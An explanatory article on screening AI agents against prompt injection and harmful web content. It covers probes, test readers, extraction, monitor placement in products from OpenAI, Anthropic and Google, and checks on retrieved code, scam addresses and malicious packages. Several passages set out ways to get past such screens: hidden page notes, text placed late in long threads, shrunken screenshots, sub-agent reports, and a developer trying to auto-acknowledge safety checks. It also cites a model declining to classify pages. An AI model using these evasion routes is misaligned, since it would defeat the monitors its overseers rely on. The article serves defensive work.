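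Flexibility takes a lot of computation. OpenAI's larger model, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, has 117 billion parameters, with 5.1 billion active at a time, and OpenAI says it fits on one H100, a high-end data-centre chip. The smaller model has 21 billion parameters, with 3.6 billion active. OpenAI says that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computation in some of its recent launches. It runs small, fast classifiers first to choose what the reasoning model should read. It also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

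General models also don't produce a dependable score. Zhang and colleagues found that the leading models' answers could not serve as calibrated probabilities, so a developer can't set a threshold that yields, say, a 1% false positive rate. Some models also decline to classify some pages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 419 to 669 of the 3,680 test pages, depending on its settings, and the researchers counted each refusal as a flag. With reasoning enabled, it was among the most accurate general models in their test, but it typically took 23 seconds or more per page, compared with about two seconds for GPT-5.

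### Probes on internal activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations or hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. Probes need access to the model's activations, so they suit companies that run their own models. A developer who rents a model over the internet usually can't add one.

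An influential early version, TaskTracker, comes from Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*. The researchers wanted to detect "task drift", in which retrieved text changes what the model takes its task to be. First, the model reads only the user's request, inside a prompt that asks it to list the requests it is about to carry out. The software records the activations at the last token. Then the model reads the request together with the retrieved text, and the software records the same activations again. For a given layer, the difference is

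Δ = h(request + retrieved text) − h(request)

where h stands for the list of activations. A linear classifier multiplies each number in Δ by a learned weight, adds up the results with a constant c, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·Δ + c))

If p is high, the retrieved text has probably introduced a new task. To train the weights w, the researchers took paragraphs from a set of reading-comprehension questions and inserted unrelated, harmless tasks, such as trivia questions, into some of them. Although the training data contained no jailbreaks or malicious instructions, the probe still separated clean from contaminated text almost perfectly on test data that did. Its AUC, the chance that a random contaminated text scores higher than a random clean one, was at least 0.99 on all six models tested.

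One experiment suggests that the probe detects more than the presence of a question. The researchers compared texts that told the model to answer a question with texts that mentioned the same question in passing and answered it. Using the early layers of Phi-3, a small model, the probe could barely distinguish the two (AUC about 0.6), but from the middle layers on, its AUC was around 0.99. The early layers presumably reflect the words themselves, and the later layers reflect how the model interprets them.

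Abdelnabi and colleagues count any instruction the model might take from retrieved text as a violation, even a harmless one. This rule is sensible for a system that summarises documents but more awkward for a coding agent that reads a forum thread to find a command to run.

TaskTracker needs additional runs of the model. A probe can avoid them by reading the hidden state once, just before the agent's next step, from activations the agent computes anyway. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) tests this design on six open models performing AgentDojo tasks. In the usual evaluation, the probes had AUCs of 0.97 or higher. But a simple formula using seven facts about the conversation, such as its length so far and the length of the tool outputs, reached 0.96 to 0.98 in the same applications without using the model's activations. The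 usual evaluation compares the moment of attack with other moments in the same conversations, so a probe can do well by learning when attacks tend to arrive.

The researchers therefore compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injection. They also made harmless notices in the same format as the attack. At the default threshold, the standard probe flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the harmless notices. It also flagged 90% of ordinary instructions to people, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. This is over-defence again, triggered by timing and formatting instead of words.

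Kale and Vishwanath mostly fixed this by adding clean twins, harmless notices and attacks stripped of their formatting to the training data. The retrained probe flagged 17% of the twins, 11% of the notices and 33% of the ordinary instructions. It raised even fewer false alarms in applications missing from the training data, but there it caught only 58% of the unformatted attacks at the default threshold, compared with 95% for the standard probe. It is therefore still better used to send suspicious items to a slower model than to make the final decision. TaskTracker's subtraction avoids part of the problem because both readings share the same request.

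Probes for agents that work from screenshots need similar care. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes one that reads 107,520 numbers at every step but was tested on only 20 examples. With so many inputs and so few tests, an almost perfect score is weak evidence that the probe detects injections themselves. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes a system that, when its probe detects a likely injection, begins the agent's next reply with a written piece of reasoning instead of blocking the content.

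### Test readers

A test reader detects attacks by exposing a vulnerable language model to the untrusted text and checking whether the text diverts it. In known-answer detection, an early version of this method, the software gives a disposable model a secret key and tells it to repeat the key after reading the text. If the model repeats the key, the text has probably not diverted it. If the model does something else, the software flags the text. The method doesn't need a definition of an attack or a list of suspicious words.

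A well-trained modern model might ignore the injection and repeat the key, which would make it a poor detector. Shi and colleagues describe a later system, DataSentinel, that therefore trains the reader to be easier to hijack. It trains the injections and the reader against each other, the injections to escape detection and the reader to expose them. When Shi and colleagues tested DataSentinel, it flagged only 0.1% of clean tool outputs but missed 49% of contaminated ones. An attack can divert an agent in the middle of a task without stopping the reader from repeating the key.

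*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) includes a test reader that is closer to an agent's real situation. Its CheckTool module shows the tool output to a language model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If the model doesn't, the text goes to the agent. Otherwise, the software can reject the text or ask the model to remove whatever prompted the call.

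With Qwen3-32B, CheckTool mistook normal data for triggers and removed it, so the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 84% to 42%. It could easily remove useful text from the forum thread too, since advice to install tzdata might well prompt a tool call. CheckTool would also miss text that only makes the agent write a false answer, because writing one requires no tool.

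*Canary*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, uses three inexpensive models without tools to screen untrusted material before a more powerful agent reads it. Each model reads the material under a written policy and may answer only "harmful" or "harmless". Canary passes the material if two models vote "harmless" and otherwise blocks it, including when there is no clear result. Although GitHub Next compares Canary to the bird that miners sent ahead of them, it doesn't watch for diversion as a test reader would, so it is closer to PromptArmor with a vote added. The strict format does provide some of a test reader's protection, because a model that an injection has diverted into writing something else hasn't cast a valid vote. An injection that persuades two of the models to answer "harmless" would still get through.

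The screening model's policy defines what counts as harm. GitHub Next gives the example of a software update that adds a script that runs on installation, and a note telling AI reviewers not to mention the script. The note would violate a policy on prompt injection, while the script would violate one on malicious packages.

GitHub Next tested Canary on 590 package updates and agent conversations, half of them harmful. It made the harmless conversations by removing the injections from hostile ones, much like Kale and Vishwanath's twins. The best group of three inexpensive models missed 4 of the 295 harmful items, and Claude Opus 4.8 on its own missed 3. Neither blocked a harmless item. The group used about 53,000 tokens per item, compared with 32,000 for Opus, because all three models read every item. It still cost less than half as much at GitHub's June 2026 billing rates.

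### Extraction

Yu and colleagues' main proposal, a module called ParseData, filters a tool's output without needing a verdict. Before the agent receives the output, the software prompts a language model to specify the data the agent expects, its format, and its logical limits. An age, for example, should be a number between 0 and 120. The model then extracts the data that fits this description, and the agent receives only that. If the coding agent needed only the name of a package, it would receive "tzdata" and nothing from the rogue reply.

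This resembles the fixed-category exception in Willison's two-model design, but it is looser. A language model extracts the data after reading the hostile text, and the result can be any string that fits the description. An attacker can exploit this without giving any command. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a user wants to pay a doctor, and planted text supplies the wrong email address for the doctor. The address passes because it has the correct format, and the name of a malicious package would pass for the same reason.

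With gpt-oss-120b running the agent, ParseData reduced the success rate of the strongest attack tested from 26% to 4.5%. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 62% to 55%, partly because each additional step gives the model another chance to make a mistake. Some tasks, such as summarising an email, need the whole text, so extraction may leave the injection in place. The researchers added CheckTool for these cases. Together, the two modules reduced the attack success rate to 0.5%, but the agent completed only 48% of ordinary tasks.

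The table compares the five approaches, with speeds from the hardware and models in the published tests.

| Approach | Speed | Main cost | Explanation given | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 19–92 milliseconds per 512 tokens for Prompt Guard 2; under a second for BrowseSafe | Collecting and updating labelled examples | A score | Flags harmless text that resembles attacks; misses new wording or hiding places |
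| General model with a policy | About two seconds to more than 20 | A language model reads every item, sometimes several times | A label and, if requested, a written reason that may be wrong | Varies with the model and the policy; small models flag or miss far too much |
| Probe | Almost no delay if it reuses the agent's activations | Access to the model's internals, and training for each model | A score | Flags harmless instructions; can miss plainly worded attacks in new applications |
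| Test reader | At least one additional model run per item | The additional run, plus training for DataSentinel | The reader's failure to return the key, or the tool it tried to call | Misses text that doesn't divert the reader; CheckTool also removes useful data |
| Extraction | At least two additional model runs per tool call | The additional runs and more failed tasks | None, only the extracted data | Drops data the task needs; passes false data in the right format |

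## Where does the screen sit, and what happens when it flags something?

Someone has to decide in advance whether the coding agent must wait for the screening model's result when it opens the forum thread about the Windows crash, and what the agent receives if the screen flags the thread. These two choices determine how long the programmer waits, how much disruption a false alarm causes, and how much hostile text the agent may have read before anything stops it.

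### Before, alongside, or on each screenshot

The most cautious arrangement screens the thread before it enters the agent's context. The agent has read none of the thread when the verdict arrives, so the software can still withhold all of it. But the agent has to wait for the screen at every tool call. If the screen takes s seconds and the agent's model takes p seconds to plan its next step, the two together take s + p seconds. Over 200 tool calls, a small classifier that takes 92 milliseconds per call adds about 18 seconds. A general model that takes two seconds adds nearly seven minutes, and one that takes 23 seconds adds more than an hour.

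The two models can instead start on the thread at the same time. The step then takes the longer of s and p, so a two-second screen adds no delay if planning takes four seconds. But the agent may have read the whole thread and drafted its next action before the screen finishes. This is safe only if the software holds that action, or any written answer to the user, until the screen is done. If the screen flags the thread, cancelling the action isn't enough, because the thread and any reasoning the model wrote about it are still in the agent's context, and the agent will plan its next step from them.

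Some agents operate a browser or desktop by looking at screenshots, and a screening model can check each one. The check can run before planning or alongside it, so the same arithmetic applies, but the number of checks depends on how often the agent takes a screenshot. Filling in a long form on a single page might require a dozen checks of almost the same image.

Newer tools take fewer screenshots because the model can request several actions at once. In an example from Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, Claude clicks and types before asking for a screenshot. The agent doesn't see the screens in between, so an injection on one of them can't influence it. But the page can change partway through the batch, so a later click may land on something the agent never saw.

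Google, OpenAI and Anthropic give no delay figures in their descriptions of the systems below.

### Five responses to a flag

| Response | What the agent receives | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the content and return an error | A message that the thread is unavailable | The agent loses the advice about tzdata and has to look elsewhere |
| Remove the suspect part | The thread without the rogue reply | The agent loses one passage, which may be the useful one |
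| Pass the content on with a warning | The whole thread and a note of caution | Usually small, unless the agent becomes too wary to use good advice |
| Pause and ask the user | Nothing further until the user answers | The user's time, or the whole task if nobody is there |
| Block the next action | The whole thread, if screening runs alongside planning | A wasted step, and possibly a correct action |

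Withholding flagged content works only if the screen covers every route to it. An agent that can't open a page with its browsing tool may try to download it with a shell command, so the output of that command needs screening too. The error message shouldn't quote the passage that triggered it, since the agent would read the passage anyway.

Removing part of the text, as PromptArmor does, requires the screening model to find exactly where the attack begins and ends, which is harder than deciding whether the text contains one.

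Pausing lets a person decide, and that person may have information the screen lacks. The recipient of OpenAI's fake restructuring email, for example, would probably remember whether the meeting had taken place. But people stop reading warnings that appear too often. Anthropic found that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Those requests were about ordinary commands and file changes, so the figure doesn't show that users would approve a real attack. It suggests, though, that a rare, serious warning should look different from a routine one.

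### OpenAI's Operator and its successors

Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025, was an agent that used its own web browser by processing screenshots and controlling a mouse and keyboard. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a second model, the prompt injection monitor, that checked the screen during a task. If it detected a possible injection, it paused the agent and warned the user. On sites such as email services, Operator also paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page, so the user was likely to be present if a warning appeared there.

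In May 2025, OpenAI rebuilt Operator on a newer model, o3, but kept the same monitor. In an addendum on the new version, OpenAI (2025) calls the monitor the primary layer of defence against prompt injection and says it takes in the current screenshot. The monitor and the agent therefore both worked from screenshots, so neither could read text further down a page until the agent scrolled to it, or text that the browser didn't display at all. The two documents establish that the agent stopped acting. They don't say whether its model could read a screenshot before the monitor had finished with it, so the agent may already have had the flagged content in its context.

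ChatGPT agent followed in July 2025. It could read web pages as text or through a visual browser, run commands in a terminal, and connect to services such as Google Drive. A monitor that looked only at screenshots would have missed much of what the agent read. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) mentions "multiple automated monitors and filters", which OpenAI can update quickly, but does not specify where they sit or what they do after flagging something. It lists only some of the product's defences because attackers could read the list too.

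OpenAI's Atlas browser, launched in October 2025, also had an agent mode. OpenAI says its defences included monitoring and safety instructions in the model's context, but again doesn't describe the monitor. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* that Atlas would close on 9 August 2026 and that its features would move to the ChatGPT desktop app. The app has a built-in browser and can use a separate one on OpenAI's servers. It is unclear from these sources whether Operator's monitor is still in use.

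OpenAI extended Operator's check to outside developers in March 2025, through its programming interface (API). When the check finds something, the API reports a pending safety check and rejects the next request until the developer's software acknowledges it. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, someone automating a Windows computer kept getting this error, including for a check with the code "malicious_instructions", and asked how to make the agent ignore the error and continue.

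A program that acknowledged every check automatically would solve that developer's problem, but then nobody would read the warnings. In its current documentation, OpenAI offers a sample program that stops at a pending check, and tells developers to add a human approval step only when their application can handle it. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for the same developers, also suggests telling the agent itself to stop and ask the user if it sees anything that looks like prompt injection. This requires almost nothing extra, but it relies on the model that the attacker is trying to mislead.

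### Claude Code and Anthropic's other agents

In Claude Code's auto mode, the screen, which Anthropic calls a probe, runs on the company's servers between the tool and the agent. Flagged content still reaches the agent's model, with a warning added. Reading a file doesn't need approval from Claude Code's separate action check, because reading changes nothing, but the probe still scans the file's contents.

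A warning suits a coding agent because so much harmless material looks suspicious, including security articles and test files full of sample attacks. If the probe wrongly flags the forum thread, the agent can still read about tzdata and install it. If the flag is right, the rogue reply stays in the context for the rest of the session and the agent has to keep resisting it, so the warning must stay there too. If the software summarizes a long conversation and keeps a claim from the thread but drops the warning, the agent may later treat the claim as reliable.

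The probe also runs too late to stop the tool itself from doing harm. If the agent installs a package that runs a malicious script during installation, the script will already have run by the time the probe reads the installer's messages. Preventing that would take an action check before the command runs.

Anthropic handles flags differently in its other products. Its computer use tool, which lets Claude control a desktop, comes with classifiers that scan screenshots and anything else the tool returns. In 2025, Anthropic said that if the classifiers flagged a screenshot, they would steer the model to ask the user for confirmation before its next action. Anthropic now says the model checks whether a flagged instruction came from the user before acting on it. Both responses depend on the model doing what the warning recommends, but the newer one doesn't always require someone to be present.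 Customers can ask Anthropic to turn the protection off, for example if no human is involved in their process.

According to Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026), these classifiers are on by default for the company's official computer use tool, but developers who built their own tool have to apply for access. Two agents running the same Claude model on the same website may therefore have different protection.

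Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* describes two classifiers in the company's browser extension. One checks incoming content, and the other checks every action before it runs. When either flags a risk, the extension blocks the action or pauses for the user's approval.

### Chrome's two approaches

Google's agent in Chrome uses the parallel arrangement. Parker says a classifier checks every page the agent sees while the main model is planning. If the classifier flags content as a deliberate attempt to turn the model against the user's goal, Chrome blocks actions based on that content. It can do this because the browser carries out the agent's clicks. The check adds little delay if the classifier finishes before the main model does. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews the proposed actions without reading the page.

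Deciding which actions are "based on" flagged content could be hard in a long session. An agent that has read 40 pages might base its next click on several of them. Parker doesn't explain how Chrome links an action to flagged content, or whether a flagged page stays in the model's context after the browser blocks an action.

Chrome's design also removes some content without waiting for a verdict. Many pages contain frames, which are smaller pages from other sites, such as advertisements. Under the full design, the model never receives frames from sites unrelated to its task. Google began with a simpler version that keeps a single list of sites the agent may both read and act on.

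In June 2026, Google published security guidance for outside developers whose agents use WebMCP, a system through which websites offer tools to AI agents in the browser, such as a tool for searching a shop's products. Google recommends scanning a tool's output and, if a classifier detects an injection, returning an error so that the agent never sees the output (Google, 2026). The guidance doesn't describe what Chrome's own agent does.

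The guidance also recommends scanning the page and the descriptions of its tools before the agent uses any of the tools. The website supplies these descriptions, which are easy to overlook because they seem like part of the software. The agent reads them before it calls any tool, so a screen that checked only tool output would start too late to catch an attack in them.

Returning an error is simpler to implement than Chrome's parallel design because the developer doesn't have to trace an action back to a page or remove text that the model has already read. But users have to wait for each scan, and a false alarm makes the website's tool look broken.

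### Seeing the same page

All of these designs can fail if the screen and the agent receive different versions of a page. Saxton's October 2026 article about his fake council page on bin collections shows how easily this can happen. Four of the page's six notes to AI assistants survived text extraction because the software kept all text in the body of the page and ignored the styling rules that tell a browser what to hide.

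Saxton tested only the extracted text. The other two columns below follow from how browsers normally display pages.

| Where the note was | In the page's code | In the extracted text | In a screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comment in the code | Yes | No | No |
| An image's alt text, which describes it for people who can't see it | Yes | No | No |
| A block that the browser doesn't display | Yes | Yes | No |
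| White text on a white background | Yes | Yes | No |
| An element one pixel in size | Yes | Yes | No |
| A visible note | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the agent read a page's extracted text but the screen checked screenshots, the screen would see only one of the four notes that reached the agent. A screen that read the page's code would see all six notes, but it might block the page because of a comment that the agent would never receive. Such false alarms could be common, since most of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were in places that browsers never display.

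Saxton's agents ignored all four notes, whether he asked about the bins from his phone, through a run set up like his scheduled jobs, or through a research agent that could send email. He tested one page on one home system, so this is weak evidence about how well agents resist hidden notes. It is much better evidence about extraction, because the extraction software handles pages with the same structure in the same way.

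The screen should read at least everything that the agent will read. It is safest to run the check just before the software adds the text to the agent's context, after any extraction, translation or unpacking of files. Screening other versions of the content as well can help. For example, comparing the extracted text with a screenshot would reveal that someone had hidden three of Saxton's four surviving notes, which the text alone doesn't show.

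For high-risk content, Google suggests converting untrusted text to Base64, which writes data as letters, digits and symbols, so that the agent can easily distinguish it from instructions. The encoded text takes up about a third more space. The screen should read the text before the software encodes it, because a classifier trained on ordinary text would make little sense of the encoded version.

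The screen should also judge the copy of a page that the agent will receive instead of fetching its own, because some websites may serve AI visitors a different page and others change after loading. Agents that click on things plan from a saved screenshot but act on the live page, which may have changed in between. Sample code from OpenAI therefore checks that a click is allowed and then checks again just before performing it.

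### Long pages, images and sub-agents

An attacker can get text past a screen that stops reading a long page before the agent does. If the screen reads only the first 5,000 words of a forum thread, for example, the attacker can reply late in the discussion. Splitting the thread into segments and screening each one closes this gap but causes more false alarms. Google instead recommends that the software reject any tool response over a fixed size limit. This prevents the agent from reading anything the screen has skipped, but it also blocks long threads that contain the answer the agent needs.

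If an agent views images, the model screening its content needs to read them too. Text extraction leaves out any words inside a picture, so a text classifier would miss commands written there. Anthropic says its browser classifiers look for commands in hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive parts of an interface.

If the screening model sees a smaller copy of a screenshot than the agent does, it could miss text that the agent can read. Anthropic says its API shrinks large screenshots before the model sees them, to at most 1.15 megapixels for the Claude 4.6 models and 3.75 for Opus 4.7. A checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 4K display is about 5 pixels wide once the image shrinks to 1280 by 720, and small print becomes illegible. OpenAI advises developers to send screenshots at full resolution, up to 10.24 megapixels.

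Claude can also zoom in on part of the screen later and receive a sharper image, which may reveal text that was illegible in the full screenshot. A developer who screened only full screenshots would miss this text. The zoomed image needs its own check because it is another tool result.

Many agents can also hand part of a job to a sub-agent, which works separately and sends back a report. Suppose the coding agent sends one to read ten forum threads about the crash. The main agent never sees the threads, but the report could still include content from them, such as advice to attach the project's settings file to a bug report.

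Claude Code's sub-agents have the same protections as the main agent, so the probe scans each thread as the sub-agent reads it. When the sub-agent finishes, a classifier reviews everything the sub-agent did. If something looks wrong, the software still delivers the sub-agent's report but puts a security warning before it. Anthropic added this review because a web page could take over a sub-agent partway through a harmless assignment.

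The classifier that reviews the sub-agent is given its actions, but not tool output or the agent's own writing. It could catch a sub-agent that tried to send files away, but it would find nothing wrong in the actions of one that only read threads and wrote down bad advice. Screening the text of the report would help, but this is harder than screening the original thread, because the sub-agent has rewritten the advice in its own words, without the odd phrasing or hidden formatting that might have revealed the attack. The main agent also receives the advice from a sub-agent it chose to send.

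## How is code found by web search screened?

When the coding agent looks up the Windows crash, it may find code to copy as well as a package to install. A screen can check whether someone wrote that code to do harm, whether it has a security weakness, and whether it suits the task. Code can pass one of these checks and fail another. Code that steals passwords can be well written and run correctly, a well-meant forum answer can leave a program open to attack, and safe, correct code can solve a slightly different problem from the programmer's.

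This snippet, which looks up a customer's orders, has a security weakness:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

It works for most names. But it joins the name to the database command, so a customer called O'Brien would cause an error, because the apostrophe in the name ends the quoted text early. The same flaw allows SQL injection, since someone could type part of a command instead of a name. A reviewing model should point to the first line, name the weakness and suggest sending the name separately:

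```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", (name,))
```

The model should also explain that the danger depends on whether strangers can supply the name, which the snippet alone doesn't show. It shouldn't call the snippet malicious, because programmers write code like this by accident, and blocking the page as an attack would hide a useful answer that needs a small fix.

### Code that is wrong for the task

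Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Induced Issues in Web-Augmented LLM Code Generation*, measured how often web search makes a model's code worse. They had models solve basic Python problems with and without search. They tested three commercial search services, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and six models that received the top three Google results through open-source software. They gave each model three attempts at each problem and counted it as solved only if all three passed the problem's tests.

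Search helped slightly overall, but it caused many new errors. With search, o4-mini solved 48 problems it had failed without it, and failed 44 it had solved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 34 and lost 11, while DeepSeek-R1 gained 15 and lost 15. Averaged over the nine systems, there were 73 new errors for every 100 newly solved problems. Some of these changes may be chance, since one bad attempt in three was enough to turn a success into a failure. The researchers point out that they searched the web for every problem, which may exaggerate how often search causes new errors in practice. All the models are now old.

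Two of the researchers read the 93 pages behind 40 of the failures to find the causes. Sixty-four pages solved a different problem from the one in the test, nine addressed the right problem with faulty code, and 20 were fine. One task was to check whether two words use the same characters. The model copied code that also compared how often each character appeared, which was correct for the page's problem but not for the test's. That page contained nothing that a screen for malice or security weaknesses should flag. To detect the mismatch, the screen would need the user's exact request.

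Wang and colleagues built a system called Sherlock to find and repair such pages. It is meant for companies that run models with web search, and it corrects their stored copies of pages before later searches retrieve them. Sherlock starts with a problem that the model solves without search but fails with it. It compares the failed code with every snippet on the retrieved pages, looking for similar text, structure and data flow, and then compares individual lines. This can reveal what the model copied even if it renamed the variables.

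Next, a language model describes what each copied snippet is for, without considering the user's problem, and then judges whether that purpose matches the problem. If it does, Sherlock runs the snippet against the tests. Sherlock replaces code that fails the tests with a solution that has already passed them. If the code is meant for a different problem, Sherlock leaves it unchanged and adds a note explaining when it applies. It also records the date, so that the company can check the page again if the original changes.

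In a test on 288 hand-labelled pages, Sherlock's precision was at least 95.8% on each of five benchmarks, and its recall was between 90% and 94%. High scores were easy to get on this test because 242 of the pages were bad. A rule that flagged every page would have had an overall F1 score of 91%, and Sherlock's works out at about 94%. The published rates imply that Sherlock flagged 7 of the 46 good pages, a false positive rate of 15%.

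The repairs are better evidence that the system is useful. After the repairs, models solved 71% to 100% of the affected problems, depending on the model and benchmark. Sherlock's average was 87%, compared with 47% for the best of three existing methods that try to compensate for bad pages during the search. Some of this improvement came from the fact that a repaired page could contain a tested solution to the same problem. But 83 of the repaired pages had also appeared in 96 tasks that models already solved correctly, and the repairs broke none of those solutions. Each case took about three seconds, mostly for the language model's comparison.

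Sherlock needs tests or some other way to recognise a correct answer. A company can provide these for common building blocks, such as operations on lists, but not for every question a programmer might ask. In the running example, the agent can install tzdata and see whether the program still crashes, which would show whether the advice worked but not whether the package was safe.

### Addresses that lead to scams

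Malicious code can also do what the user asked. In November 2024, a ChatGPT user asked for a script to buy cryptocurrency tokens, and the script sent his wallet's private key to a scam service. He lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes of running it. Wang and colleagues attribute the malicious code to ChatGPT's web search, which they say retrieved the scammers' documentation. Chen, Saba and colleagues (2026), in *Scam2Prompt*, use the same case to illustrate a different danger, that models reproduce scam addresses from their training data. If they are right, a screen that checked only retrieved pages would have missed the scam address, because it wasn't on any of those pages.

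Chen and colleagues tested for this by having models turn the text of known scam sites into ordinary programming requests. They gave the requests to four models without web search, and about 4.2% of the resulting programs contained an address that at least one of three security services flagged as malicious. They then collected 1,377 requests that led all four models to produce such code. They chose these requests for being difficult, so the rates below don't measure how often the problem occurs in everyday use.

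On this harder set, GPT-4o produced malicious code for 50.04% of requests (689 programs). When Chen and colleagues gave it web search and told it to refuse if any address in its code was unsafe, the rate fell to 29.41% (405 programs). With these changes, the model refused 208 requests and wrote 76 more harmless programs than before. The researchers added search and the instruction together, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

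In many of the remaining failures, the search found nothing about the address and the model used it anyway. In others, the search results didn't clearly identify the site as a scam, or they did but the model failed to act on them. Unclear results are likely when scammers write much of the material about their own services. The group behind the 2024 theft had spread its documentation across GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that programmers trust. A screen could instead require evidence that an address is genuine, but that would block legitimate services that few people have written about.

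General content filters were much less effective. Llama Guard 3, Meta's model for detecting harmful content, flagged only 8.4% of 3,452 malicious programs written by newer models, and OpenAI's moderation service flagged none. Chen and colleagues recommend extracting every address from the finished code and looking it up in databases of known scams. This would also catch addresses that came from the model's memory. Their experiment can't measure how well this would work because they used similar databases to decide which addresses were malicious. They also found 62 scam sites missing from one major database, which has since added them.

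### Malicious packages

A package is harder to judge than an address because malicious and harmless packages use many of the same functions. A function that runs shell commands can be used to build a program or to give an attacker control of the computer. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a gap between capability and intent. The study tested 11 tools on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 popular, harmless packages from npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. The table shows four of the results, with false positive rates calculated from the published figures.

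| Tool | How it judges a package | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Packj, without running the code | Rules that flag any sensitive function | 98.7% | 86% |
| GuardDog | Rules that, among other things, trace data from sensitive sources to the network | 89.9% | 2.5% |
| SocketAI | A language model reads the code | 44.4% | 0.7% |
| IntelGuard | A language model compares the code with known attacks | 93.8% | 1.5% |

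SocketAI and IntelGuard both used GPT-4.1 mini, so the choice of model doesn't explain the gap in recall. IntelGuard first retrieves similar cases from a collection based on more than 8,000 threat reports. SocketAI gives the model only the code, then prompts it to challenge its initial findings, which often led it to drop correct ones. SocketAI also reads no more than 20 files per package. Guo and colleagues rebuilt SocketAI from a published description, so the commercial version may perform better. GuardDog's result may be slightly too high, because the experts who labelled the malicious packages used GuardDog to help find suspicious code.

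GuardDog took about 2.6 seconds per package, while SocketAI took 146. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest running GuardDog on every package and sending only the ones it flags to a language model. The model could then correct GuardDog's false alarms, but it could not catch attacks that GuardDog had missed.

In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with various prompts and settings. The models caught most malicious packages but often flagged harmless ones. In 51% of the combinations of model, prompt and settings, fewer than half of the flagged packages were malicious. GPT-4.1 was almost perfect, but the test used one file from each of 103 packages. Only 10 of the packages were malicious, so missing one lowered recall by 10 percentage points.

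Ryan and colleagues also asked the models to identify what made 370 malicious packages dangerous. The models were fairly good at spotting visible actions, such as running a shell command, but missed 75% of cases in which a package's name imitated a popular one. An attacker might use such a name to target someone looking for tzdata. A model would need a list of popular packages to detect this reliably, since the code may contain no clue. The researchers recommend using models to choose packages for human review, but not relying on the models' explanations.

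Simpler classifiers can also do well. In *MalGuard* (2025), the best conventional classifiers had precision and recall of about 98% on Python packages, close to the 99% that GPT-3.5-turbo achieved on a smaller sample of 600. But their accuracy may fall as attacks change. In Guo and colleagues' study, one conventional classifier caught 87% of the malicious packages from 2021 but only 39% of those from 2023, when attackers were writing shorter, plainer code that looked more like ordinary packages. IntelGuard stayed above 91% throughout. Its reference cases describe what attacks do, which changes less than how their code looks.

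### Security weaknesses

The mistake in the database query at the start of this section is visible in one line, so a rule can detect it. Meta's *code shield* describes CodeShield, a tool that uses such rules to look for more than 50 types of weakness. It scans in two stages, starting with lightweight pattern matching, so that it can run while a model is writing code. Meta designed it for code that models generate, but the same rules could check a snippet from a web page.

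In *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023), Meta's researchers tested the detector behind CodeShield on 50 hand-labelled pieces of model-written code per programming language. The detector had 96% precision and 79% recall. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) repeats these figures and acknowledges that CodeShield may miss some insecure code.

A more recent test shows how much recall depends on the type of weakness. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) used two common rule-based tools, Semgrep and Bandit, to check Python programs written by three models. On one benchmark, the tools flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure. Many of the weaknesses had no recognisable pattern. For example, if a program lets any visitor delete any account, the problem is a missing check, which a rule that searches for dangerous lines can't detect.

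A language model can consider what the program is for and might notice that the check is missing. There is less evidence on how reliably models do this. *When Developer Aid Becomes Security Debt* (Kozak, Zilouchian Moghaddam and Sivaraman, 2025) used GPT-4o to check the steps a coding agent took while setting up software for insecure actions, such as writing passwords into scripts or giving every user full access to a file. Of 500 hand-labelled steps, 18 were insecure. GPT-4o caught 11 of them (61%) and raised no false alarms. Most of the misses were ambiguous cases, in which a shortcut might have been acceptable in a test environment. The researchers had refined GPT-4o's instructions using the same 500 steps, so it would probably do worse on new ones. The study also tested a check on an agent's actions, so it is only indirect evidence of how well models find flaws in retrieved code.

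Even a correct warning can lead an agent to break a program. In one of Lunghi and colleagues' tests, programs had to accept connections from outside their own container, and Semgrep flagged the setting that allowed this. Models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, which broke the programs, even though the models had been instructed to put the task ahead of the warning. Warnings were more useful when they fitted the task. On a benchmark designed around problems that tools such as Semgrep can detect, they raised the share of one model's programs that both worked and were secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. A reviewer's report should therefore explain when a weakness matters, so that the agent can compare the warning with the user's request.

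Rules that flag insecure code are also not designed to detect malice. To detect malicious code that enters a project through prompt injection, Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* combines CodeShield with the Prompt Guard classifier and a model that checks whether the agent is still pursuing its user's goal.

### Instruction files for coding agents

Some downloads contain instructions for the agent itself. One example is a skill file, a text document that tells a coding agent how to do a particular kind of work and may come with scripts to run. Developers install these files from public registries. Screening them for planted instructions doesn't help much, because the agent is supposed to follow the file's instructions. The screening model has to assess whether following them would do harm.

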